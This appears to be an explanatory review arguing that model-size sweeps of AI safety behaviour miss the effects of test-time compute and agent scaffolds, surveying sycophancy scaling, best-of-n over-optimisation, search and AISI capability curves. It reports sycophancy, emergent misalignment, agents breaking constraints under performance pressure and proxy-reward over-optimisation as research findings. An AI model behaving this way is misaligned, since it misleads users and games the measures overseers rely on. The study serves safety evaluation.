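# Test-time compute and agent scaffolds: what model-size sweeps of AI safety leave out

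## Model-size sweeps and the argument against relying on them alone

A model-size sweep measures one behaviour in language models of different sizes while keeping the rest of the set-up the same. AI safety researchers run such sweeps because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. If a good disposition holds steady from the smallest model in a series to the largest, that is some evidence that the next larger model will have it too. But an AI system can also become more capable without using a larger model. The same model can reason for longer before it answers, attempt a problem many times, use tools, or work through a task in many steps, and a sweep over size alone does not measure how these changes affect behaviour.

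### Weights, tokens, reasoning models and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. A model's size is its number of weights, or parameters, so a "7B" model has seven billion of them. The weights usually stay fixed after release. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) draws the boundary of the model around the weights, which excludes the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text) and any documents the system looks up.

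Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Every token requires computation, so the number of tokens per answer or per task is a convenient measure of test-time compute, the computation used when a trained model is in use. An ordinary chat model starts answering immediately, while a reasoning model has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs), to write out a long chain of reasoning first. Users can often set a reasoning budget, either as a token limit or as an effort setting such as "low" or "high".

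The software around a model, called the scaffold or harness, supplies tools, memory, instructions and control flow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes OpenAI's GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other applications. Many scaffolds run an agent loop, in which the model chooses an action, such as running code, and the scaffold carries it out. The scaffold then returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action.

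### How a model-size sweep works

The researcher begins with an alignment property, meaning a disposition to behave as intended. Nobody can observe a disposition directly, so the researcher measures a safety-relevant behaviour as a proxy, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests or agrees with a user who is wrong.

The researcher next chooses a family of models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recommends at least five sizes spread over a hundredfold range, all trained on the same data with the same recipe. Otherwise, differences between the small and large models may come mostly from their training rather than their size. The Pythia family meets this standard, with 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the same data in the same order, but most families do not. Every model then answers the same questions in the same wording, and the researcher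 scores all the answers by the same rule. The researcher excludes models too small to handle the task, since a 70-million-parameter model cannot be sycophantic in any meaningful sense. The researcher then plots score against size, usually with size on a logarithmic scale, and may fit a curve and extend it to models that nobody has built.

Besides the obvious things, wording and scoring, a model-size sweep also holds the reasoning budget and the scaffold fixed, whether or not anyone writes them down.

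In the best-known example, from 2022, Perez and colleagues used language models to write large sets of questions, which they used to test internal models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. Some of the questions tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, add that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for making a model helpful, did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it.

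Wei and colleagues also give an example of such a question. An invented person gives a name, a profession and an opinion, then asks for the model's view of a claim and offers two choices, "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree". The model replies by filling in one letter in a stock sentence. They put three of the Perez question sets (on language-processing research, philosophy and politics) to Google's PaLM models, and found that going from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased sycophancy by 19.8%, and going on to 540 billion added another 10.0%. When they removed the user's opinion, the models showed no preference for the answer that would have matched it, which rules out the possibility that larger models simply happen to share the views of the people in the questions. Wei and colleagues note, however, that a larger model may just be better at working out which option matches the opinion it has read,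 in which case part of the increase reflects better comprehension.

### A size sweep from 2026

In October 2026, Canale reused the Perez questions on Qwen2.5, an open model family with seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study covers agreement with a user's stated view, false answers on a test of common misconceptions, and stated dispositions such as a wish for power or survival. Canale measured each behaviour in the released base models, and then how much corrective training it took to reduce it to a fixed target.

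The second quantity is the main one. Canale calls it the alignment burden and models it as a power law,

B(N) = a · N^α,

where N is the model's size and α says how fast the burden grows. With the burden counted in training compute, an exponent below 1 means that the cost of correction grows more slowly than the model does. At α = 0.48, for example, doubling the size multiplies the cost by about 1.4.

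| Behaviour | Rate before correction, 0.5B to 72B | Exponent α of the correction cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | rises from 61% to 96% | 0.89 (interval 0.52 to 1.27) |
| Giving false answers | falls from 53% to 12% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) |
| Choosing risky dispositions | stays between 37% and 48% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) |

Within one model family tested under one protocol, one behaviour worsens with size, one improves and one hardly changes. The sycophancy exponent is too uncertain to classify, because its interval extends well below and well above 1. That interval reflects only the spread between training runs. The 2,000 test items come from just 55 distinct questions, and when Canale allowed for this in a later exploratory check, the interval widened to 0.30 to 1.49. Even extrapolating to larger models is unreliable. If a behaviour is a mixture of several, each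 with its own exponent, the fastest-growing one dominates at large sizes, so a line fitted to small models gives predictions that are too low for large ones. Canale's data give some support for this, since the exponent for risky dispositions rose from 0.48 to 0.71 in an exploratory fit that left out the models below 3 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes also differ in architecture and pretraining settings, so the trends are not effects of size alone.

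Canale reports the study's reasoning budget and scaffold only indirectly, by stating the scoring rule, which compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answer letters. Under that rule the model writes no reasoning and has no tools, so the budget is zero and there is no scaffold. Canale's list of things that could distort a sweep includes the strength of the evaluator, leaked test questions and a model's awareness that it is being tested, but not the reasoning budget or the scaffold. Canale does acknowledge that the study did not test free-form answers, and makes no claim about current frontier assistants.

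Other recent sweeps are less precise. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers, which made them broadly harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness was 0.73 for the smallest version (nano), 0.60 for the middle one and 0.80 for the full model. The method section gives no parameter counts, so the models can only be ranked by size. The researchers also drew ten responses to each question and kept the most harmful, which is a choice about test-time compute. With one response per question, all three scores would have been the same or lower.

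Model-size sweeps of sycophancy also disagree with one another. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models gave in less to a persistent user, and *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also reports that sycophancy falls with size. These results contradict those of Perez, Wei and Canale. The most likely reason is the type of question. *Claim Framing* scored accuracy, so its questions had correct answers that a larger model could stick to, while most of the Perez items ask for opinions. But knowing the answer does not always protect a model. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM models with extra instruction training rejected absurd sums almost every time, then agreed with the same sums once the user did.

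The effect of model size differs just as clearly between model families. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to hit performance targets. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, moving from 20 to 120 billion parameters turned safe conduct into unsafe conduct in 12.5% of cases. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and the reverse happened in only 1.2%. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen3 models on their own outputs and found that the resulting rise in harmful compliance grew with every step in size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A size trend therefore applies to a particular behaviour, test and model family, and is weak evidence about "alignment" in general.

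### Training a model to reason and letting it reason for longer

People who say that a system "reasons more" may mean that a developer has trained it to reason, which changes its weights and produces a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights), or that someone has let an existing checkpoint generate more tokens before it answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also distinguishes thinking that comes from training from thinking that someone programs at the time of use. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, use "test-time scaling" only for procedures that run on a fixed model.

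A model-size axis shows neither reasoning training nor extra tokens at inference. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-70B both have 70 billion parameters, but only R1-Distill was trained to reason. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that general-purpose models such as the Instruct version did not catch up with reasoning-trained ones even with a search budget of 256. When the experimenters cut the reasoning models' thinking short, their performance fell to the level of the general-purpose models. The two changes are distinct but interact, since training makes the extra tokens useful and much of its benefit doesn't appear without them.

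Studies often vary training and thinking time together. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* also found that reasoning models resisted users better than non-reasoning ones, with OpenAI's o3-mini keeping its position in debates for an average of 4.97 turns out of 5. But o3-mini has different weights from the other models in the comparison and also writes more before answering, so the result doesn't separate the effects of training and time. To isolate the effect of time, an experimenter has to run one checkpoint at several budgets. This is easy with models such as Qwen3, which has a thinking and a non-thinking mode in the same weights.

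Hariri and colleagues treat the whole inference system as the thing under evaluation. A report of a result should name the checkpoint, the prompt, the method of choosing tokens, any procedure that searches over or selects among answers, the budget and the stopping rule. By that standard, "a 72B model" is an incomplete description of what was tested.

### The argument in three premises

The case against relying on size sweeps alone concerns systems whose weights stay fixed. It runs as follows.

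1. Deployed systems gain capability through test-time compute and scaffolds while their weights stay fixed.
2. Safety-relevant behaviour changes as test-time compute and scaffolds change.
3. The effect of model size on a behaviour does not predict that change.

Therefore a sweep that varies only model size does not show that an alignment property persists at capability reached through test-time compute and scaffolds.

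Let R(N, t, s) be the rate of some bad behaviour in a model of size N, with reasoning budget t, inside scaffold s. A size sweep measures R(N, t₀, s₀) for several values of N, with t₀ and s₀ fixed at whatever the experimenter chose. In Canale's study, t₀ is zero and s₀ is empty. A company that deploys the largest model with a long reasoning budget t₁ and a scaffold s₁ that includes tools needs to know R(N, t₁, s₁). The sweep doesn't measure that rate, so estimating it from the sweep requires an extra assumption about how reasoning budget and scaffold affect the behaviour.

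The simplest such assumption is that t and s make no difference to R, which contradicts premise 2. The difference could be in either direction. If longer reasoning made a model safer, the number from the sweep would still be wrong for the deployed system, because it would understate that system's safety. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested for such changes by putting Perez questions to the same weights at different reasoning lengths.

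A more interesting assumption is that R depends only on overall capability, however the system acquired it. A small model that reasons for an hour would then behave like an equally capable larger model that answers at once. If so, one could predict the behaviour of long-running systems from a size curve by converting reasoning time into an equivalent model size. Premise 3 denies that this conversion works for behaviour, even where it works for capability. The argument depends most on this premise, which has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that size trends carry no information about the effects of time and tools, and the weak reading is that they carry too little to rely on. The conclusion needs only the weak reading. Agreement between size and reasoning length on a single behaviour would not refute that reading, but a regularity across many behaviours would.

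Premise 1 matters in practice because, if time and tools added no capability, the points off the line would include nothing more capable than what the sweep had already covered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training techniques and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone. Only the extra computation supports the premise, because post-training changes the weights. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides a clearer example. It reports that the model scored 62.7% on unfamiliar interactive games in one harness and 99.9% in another that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. With the reasoning effort set to "none" in the better harness, the score was still 96.7%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so t and s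 need separate symbols.

When a size sweep shows that an alignment property held as models grew, readers can assume without noticing that it will also hold as systems become more capable. The sweep alone does not support that conclusion. This is not an objection to using sweeps to measure the effects of size, and it does not imply that any alignment property fails when a model reasons for longer or acts through tools.

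## How longer reasoning, repeated sampling and search add capability

A model with fixed weights can use extra computation sequentially, by working longer on one attempt, or in parallel, by making several separate attempts and then settling on an answer. Tree search combines the two by comparing unfinished attempts and continuing only the promising ones. Hariri and colleagues describe all of these as ways of exploring a single tree, whose branches are the texts the model could write in reply to a prompt. The weights determine how likely each branch is. Extra computation lets the system explore more of the tree, but whether that improves the final answer depends largely on how well the system can tell good branches from bad ones.

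### One longer chain of reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can influence the ones after it, so a model that writes down intermediate results can use them later. With more tokens, it can split a problem into parts, check a step, or abandon one approach and try another. Reasoning models learn to do this in training, and software can extend their reasoning, for example by blocking the token that would end the output or by inserting a critique for the model to respond to. As Hariri and colleagues note, the weakness is that the model follows only one line of reasoning. If it misreads the question at the start, it has to detect the mistake without another attempt to compare against.

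In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied a simple form of sequential work in which a model repeatedly revises its answer. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* model and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Just asking a model to correct itself helps little on such problems, so they trained theirs further on examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a right one. Accuracy then rose gradually with each revision, even beyond the fourth. But the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, because its training examples had never included a correct answer to leave unchanged. Snell and colleagues therefore chose an answer from the whole sequence of revisions, by vote or with a second model that scored them, instead of always using the last one. A later section covers some tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy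 even without repeated revision.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt produces different answers on different runs. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each attempt (p = 5%) and makes 50 attempts (k = 50), the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The chance that at least one is right is therefore about 92%.

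The formula applies to one problem at a time, and applying it to an average success rate gives numbers that are much too high. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of a test and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 5%, but it will solve only about half of the test whether it gets fifty attempts at each problem or five thousand.

Real results look more like this second case. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt, which they call coverage, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. If every attempt at every problem had a 15.9% chance of success, 250 attempts would have solved practically all the problems. Coverage of 56%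 was still well above the 43% that the best single-attempt system had reached at the time.

Small models gained even more in proportion. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%. Some of that gain is probably guesswork, since only the final answer had to match and many MATH answers are small whole numbers. No Pythia model solved any contest problem in 10,000 attempts.

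Brown and colleagues also plotted coverage against the number of attempts, on a logarithmic scale, for models of different sizes from one family. The curves had roughly the same shape and differed mainly in their position along the attempts axis. A smaller model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of the larger model's attempts to reach the same coverage. For this one measure of capability, size and attempts can substitute for each other within a model family, at a rate that depends on the task.

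### Recognising the correct attempt

A 92% chance that at least one of fifty answers is right helps a user only if the user or the system can identify a right answer. This is easy for some tasks. Unit tests (short programs that check other programs) can run on every attempt at a piece of code, and a proof checker can do the same for formal mathematics. The system then returns an attempt that passes, so its success rate equals its coverage.

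Without such a check, most of the gain can disappear. Brown and colleagues sampled answers to MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried common methods of picking one answer from each batch. These methods missed the correct answer more than half the time, and the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

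One of those methods is majority voting, in which the system extracts the final answer from each attempt and returns the most common one. This works when the wrong answers are scattered. But if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the system more likely to return the wrong answer. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that voting accuracy approaches a limit as attempts increase, and that the limit depends only on how the model distributes its answers. The limit is higher if each vote is weighted by a score from a reward model, which is trained to judge the quality of answers, as long as the reward model is better than random at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

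Another method, best-of-n selection, generates n answers, scores each with a reward model or a verifier (a model trained to predict whether an answer is correct), and returns the answer with the highest score. Unlike voting, it can select a correct answer that appeared only once, but it can also select a wrong answer that the scorer rated too highly.

### Best-of-n and over-optimisation

Best-of-n selection leaves the weights alone but changes what the system tends to output. Researchers usually measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output of the selecting system, they take the logarithm of how much more likely it is than under the original model, and then average over outputs. The standard bound is

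KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n,

where the logarithm is natural and the unit is the nat. With n = 1 there is no selection and the bound is zero. With n = 16 it is about 1.84 nats, and with n = 60,000 it is still only about 10.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most make that output certain, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the expression keeps growing with n. For long texts the bound is usually close to the exact divergence, because the model is unlikely to write exactly the same text twice.

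Their formula for the probability of each output also implies that selection can make an output at most n times as likely as before. A kind of reply that the model writes once in a million attempts therefore stays very rare at n = 16, but at n = 10,000 it could make up as much as 1% of the system's replies if the scorer favours it. The system's behaviour depends on the scorer as well as the model.

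Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the scorer is imperfect. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with six billion parameters stand in for human judgement and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and used these proxies to select among the outputs of a language model. As n increased, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the system was picking outputs that the proxy rated ever more highly. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the curve

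R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α reflects the early benefit of selection and β the harm from overdoing it. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at d = α/β it is back where it started. They chose this form using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

The simplest explanation is that a proxy score is true quality plus some error. The highest score among a few samples mostly reflects quality, but among thousands it increasingly reflects a favourable error. Gao and colleagues show, however, that if the errors were ordinary random noise, true quality would still improve with heavier selection, only more slowly than the proxy score. A fall in quality requires something more, such as a kind of output that the proxy systematically overrates.

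Larger proxies and more proxy training data improved gold scores. The size of the model that generated the outputs mattered much less. When Gao and colleagues replaced their 1.2-billion-parameter model with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly unchanged. Two sizes are limited evidence, but this failure grows with test-time compute, and a sweep over model size could easily miss it.

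*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It finds that performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the permitted divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. Extra selection therefore stops improving performance once the divergence roughly exceeds that logarithm. Raising this limit takes a great many more comparisons, because it grows only logarithmically with their number.

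### Tree search

Voting and best-of-n selection wait until every attempt is complete, so they spend as much on an attempt that went wrong in its first line as on any other. Tree search tries to drop such attempts early. It needs a verifier that can score each step of a solution, called a process reward model. In the version of beam search that Snell and colleagues used, the system

1. samples N possible first steps;
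2. scores each of them with the process reward model;
3. keeps the best N/M and discards the rest;
4. samples M possible next steps from each survivor, which brings the total back to N, and returns to the scoring.

With N = 16 and M = 4, for example, the search keeps four partial solutions each round and generates four continuations of each. A more complex version, lookahead search, runs the solution a few steps further before scoring a step, which takes more compute per round.

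Snell and colleagues compared these methods at budgets of up to 256 generated answers. On average, beam search was clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse at large ones. Results varied widely with problem difficulty. On easy problems, a larger budget made beam search less accurate. On harder ones it stayed ahead of best-of-n, but no method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

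The outputs suggest that this happened because the process reward model scored certain kinds of text too highly. Some winning solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Gao and colleagues had measured the same effect with simple selection instead of search. The effect also explains why lookahead search, the most powerful of the methods, generally did worst when given the same amount of compute.

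### Trading test-time compute against model size

The best method depended on difficulty, so Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts, and used the best method for each level. This came close to the accuracy of best-of-n, and exceeded it in the revision experiments, with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation needed to estimate difficulty.

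They then asked whether a small model with this extra computation could replace a model with about 14 times as many parameters. To compare them fairly, they gave both the same total computation for training and use together. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for every training token, and use takes about 2 per parameter for every generated token. A small model is cheaper to train, so it can spend the savings on longer answers. If the large model is M times bigger, the small one can multiply its computation in use by

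M + 3(M − 1)/R,

where R is the number of tokens that the model will generate in use divided by the number it was trained on. For M = 14, the three cases that Snell and colleagues tested work out as follows.

| Tokens generated per training token (R) | Extra computation available to the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

A developer who expects light use can therefore run much more search per question than the developer of a popular product. The small model generally won on easy and medium problems and when R was low. The larger model was usually the better use of computation on the hardest problems or under heavy use. Search can only find solutions the model sometimes produces, and the small model hardly ever solved the hardest problems. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of computation are not exchangeable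 one for one. The setup also favored the small model, which was specially trained to revise or check MATH solutions, while the large one answered each question once, without search.

A later paper, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reports a more extreme example, in which a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 MATH problems. The best strategy depended heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared strategies on eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. They found no strategy that was always best, but with the best strategy for each compute budget, performance rose steadily as the budget grew.

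### Capability curves for frontier models

These experiments mostly used small models and short mathematics problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has since measured the gains in frontier models on much longer tasks. It presents the results as capability curves, which plot a system's score against the test-time compute allowed. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the reported score is a lower bound on what the system can do.

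In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six ran in the same simple agent loop on five benchmarks, with total budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a run's record grew too long, the software replaced older parts with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a task, but the run ended early if it kept submitting the same one. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

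Every call to the model had the same limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens. The curves therefore show the effect of longer runs with more actions and submissions, rather than of more reasoning before each action.

The table gives the average gain from the upper end of the usual published budget to the largest budget tested.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
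| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| HealthBench (hard medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

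Each curve comes from one model with fixed weights, so the two large gains directly support premise 1. Those gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, gives a much larger figure for software, a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when going from 1 to 10 million tokens. This is compatible with the small gains in the table, because McFadyen and colleagues start measuring at 7.3 and 16 million tokens, far above 1 million. AISI does not state whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues report gains in percentage points, but over different token ranges, so their results cannot settle the question. From a score of 40%, a relative gain of 25% would give 50%, while a gain of 25 points would give 65%.

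The scoring rule also makes long runs look more successful than they are. On most benchmarks, a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model had no feedback and later replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. Brown and colleagues call this measure coverage. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, so users who cannot check the answers would see only part of the gain.

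Cybersecurity tasks largely avoid this problem, because an attack either obtains its target or does not. AISI's suite includes 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a system. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of the tasks it covers were solved only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. Even at the 50-million limit, runs cost only about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

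Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve a task with the time a skilled person would need, and found that doubling the human time multiplied the tokens by roughly 1.6 to 2. With a fixed budget, agents therefore run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates an attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

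Token budgets affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures cyber capability partly by an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models in its study, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend in the horizon across models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That trend compares models with different weights, so it reflects better training as well as larger budgets.

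Newer models' advantage on cyber tasks does not extend to every benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens once it had begun to solve tasks. Newer models gained clearly more on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but this pattern was weak or absent on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Newer models also gained less from parallel attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse when ten separate runs shared the token budget than when one run had all of it.

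HealthBench is the clearest exception to the rule that more tokens help, as all six models stopped improving on it within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and a model answering a medical question has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may lack the necessary knowledge, or that the automatic grader or the scaffold may be at fault. The plateau also depends on how a system uses its tokens. Splitting the same 10 million tokens among ten separate runs raised the estimated chance of at least one good answer from 50% to 78%, although someone would still have to identify that answer.

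## How tools and agent scaffolds add capability

A model on its own can suggest a fix for a faulty program but cannot run the program to test the fix. A scaffold lets the model run the program, so the system can gather information and find its own mistakes during a task.

### One agent loop from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a parking-fee program that charges drivers for two hours when they stay exactly 60 minutes. The scaffold combines its system prompt, descriptions of the tools and the user's request into a single prompt. The model replies with a command to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage, and adds the output to the conversation. The output shows that the test for a 60-minute stay failed.

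The model next requests the file that sets the fee. The program divides the minutes by 60, drops the remainder and adds one. The model removes the added one and runs the tests again. The program now correctly charges one hour for a 60-minute stay, but it charges one hour instead of two for a 90-minute stay. After reading this result, the model rewrites the line to divide by 60 and round up, and every test passes.

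The model has no memory of its own between turns, so the scaffold sends it the conversation so far on every turn. The model can use only what the scaffold includes. On a longer task, the scaffold may save notes to a file or replace the oldest turns with a summary. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that it has finished, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time.

### What the parts of a scaffold do

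In *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026), scaffolding covers tools, prompts, context and memory management, calls to other models, and rules for selecting answers and stopping. The list includes majority voting and best-of-n selection, so the sampling methods in the previous section can be parts of a scaffold.

Having some way to act often matters more than having a particular tool. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in a separate test removed its shell, which runs commands. On 45 hard software tasks, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score in both tests, evidently because it could do the same work with the remaining tools.

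Context management controls what text the model receives. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once, and a long agent run can exceed it. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one scaffold. One supplied the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the work stalled or repeated itself. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the second version raised complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. That window is small, and the benefit should shrink when the whole conversation fits. But context management also differed between the two harnesses in which GPT-6 Astra got such different scores on ARC-AGI-3.

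Agents can also store results in memory for later use. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, describe Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager writes short programs for particular actions, saves them in a library and combines them into programs for harder actions.

A scaffold can call other models, or make further calls to the same one. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, uses a scaffold called Triframe that makes extra calls before every action. One call works out a strategy, several parallel calls propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action, which amounts to best-of-n selection at every step. Claude Code instead lets the model choose when to start subagents (separate model calls with their own instructions) to search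 through code or plan the next steps.

Even minor control rules in a scaffold can affect the result. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, which did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. On 447 tasks, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code did prompt the model to continue, and only one attempt was lost this way.

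### Error correction over many steps

The parking example needed one correction, but long tasks offer many chances to go wrong. Suppose that a task has 20 steps, that each step succeeds 95% of the time, and that one uncorrected error ruins the whole task. If the errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability

0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

Now suppose that checks such as tests find and repair four errors in five. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the probability of success becomes

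0.99^20 ≈ 82%.

The model is no better at any single step, but the system succeeds more than twice as often. On a 100-step task, checks raise the success rate from about 0.6% to about 37%. Repeated sampling could match the gain on the 20-step task, since four attempts have about an 83% chance of including a success. But that would require four full runs and a reliable way to pick a successful one.

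The calculation also assumes that checking never spoils a correct step. If it spoiled one correct step in 50, the success rate on the 20-step task would be about 56% instead of 82%. This is a real danger when the model relies only on its own judgement, as with the revision model of Snell and colleagues. A test suite gives the model outside evidence, although it can miss errors too.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where agents corrected themselves in 1,634 records of runs on three benchmarks. Agents that fixed a faulty tool call or a missed instruction during a run were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed. Agents that explicitly verified their results, such as by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. These are correlations, and agents may find it easier to correct themselves on easy tasks. Still, they are consistent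 with the idea that much of a scaffold's value comes from giving the model a chance to recover from mistakes.

### Expressing the gains as training compute

A scaffold might add ten percentage points on a coding test and a calculator fifteen on a mathematics test, but those numbers do not show which is the bigger improvement. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The calculation has four steps:

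1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same compute, and measure performance again.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A CEG of 5 therefore means that the enhancement improved that score as much as five times the training compute would have. For example, one team had a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters write 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and used a verifier to pick the best. This system outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that answered without a verifier. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the larger model had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the CEG was more than 26.

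They divided enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each.

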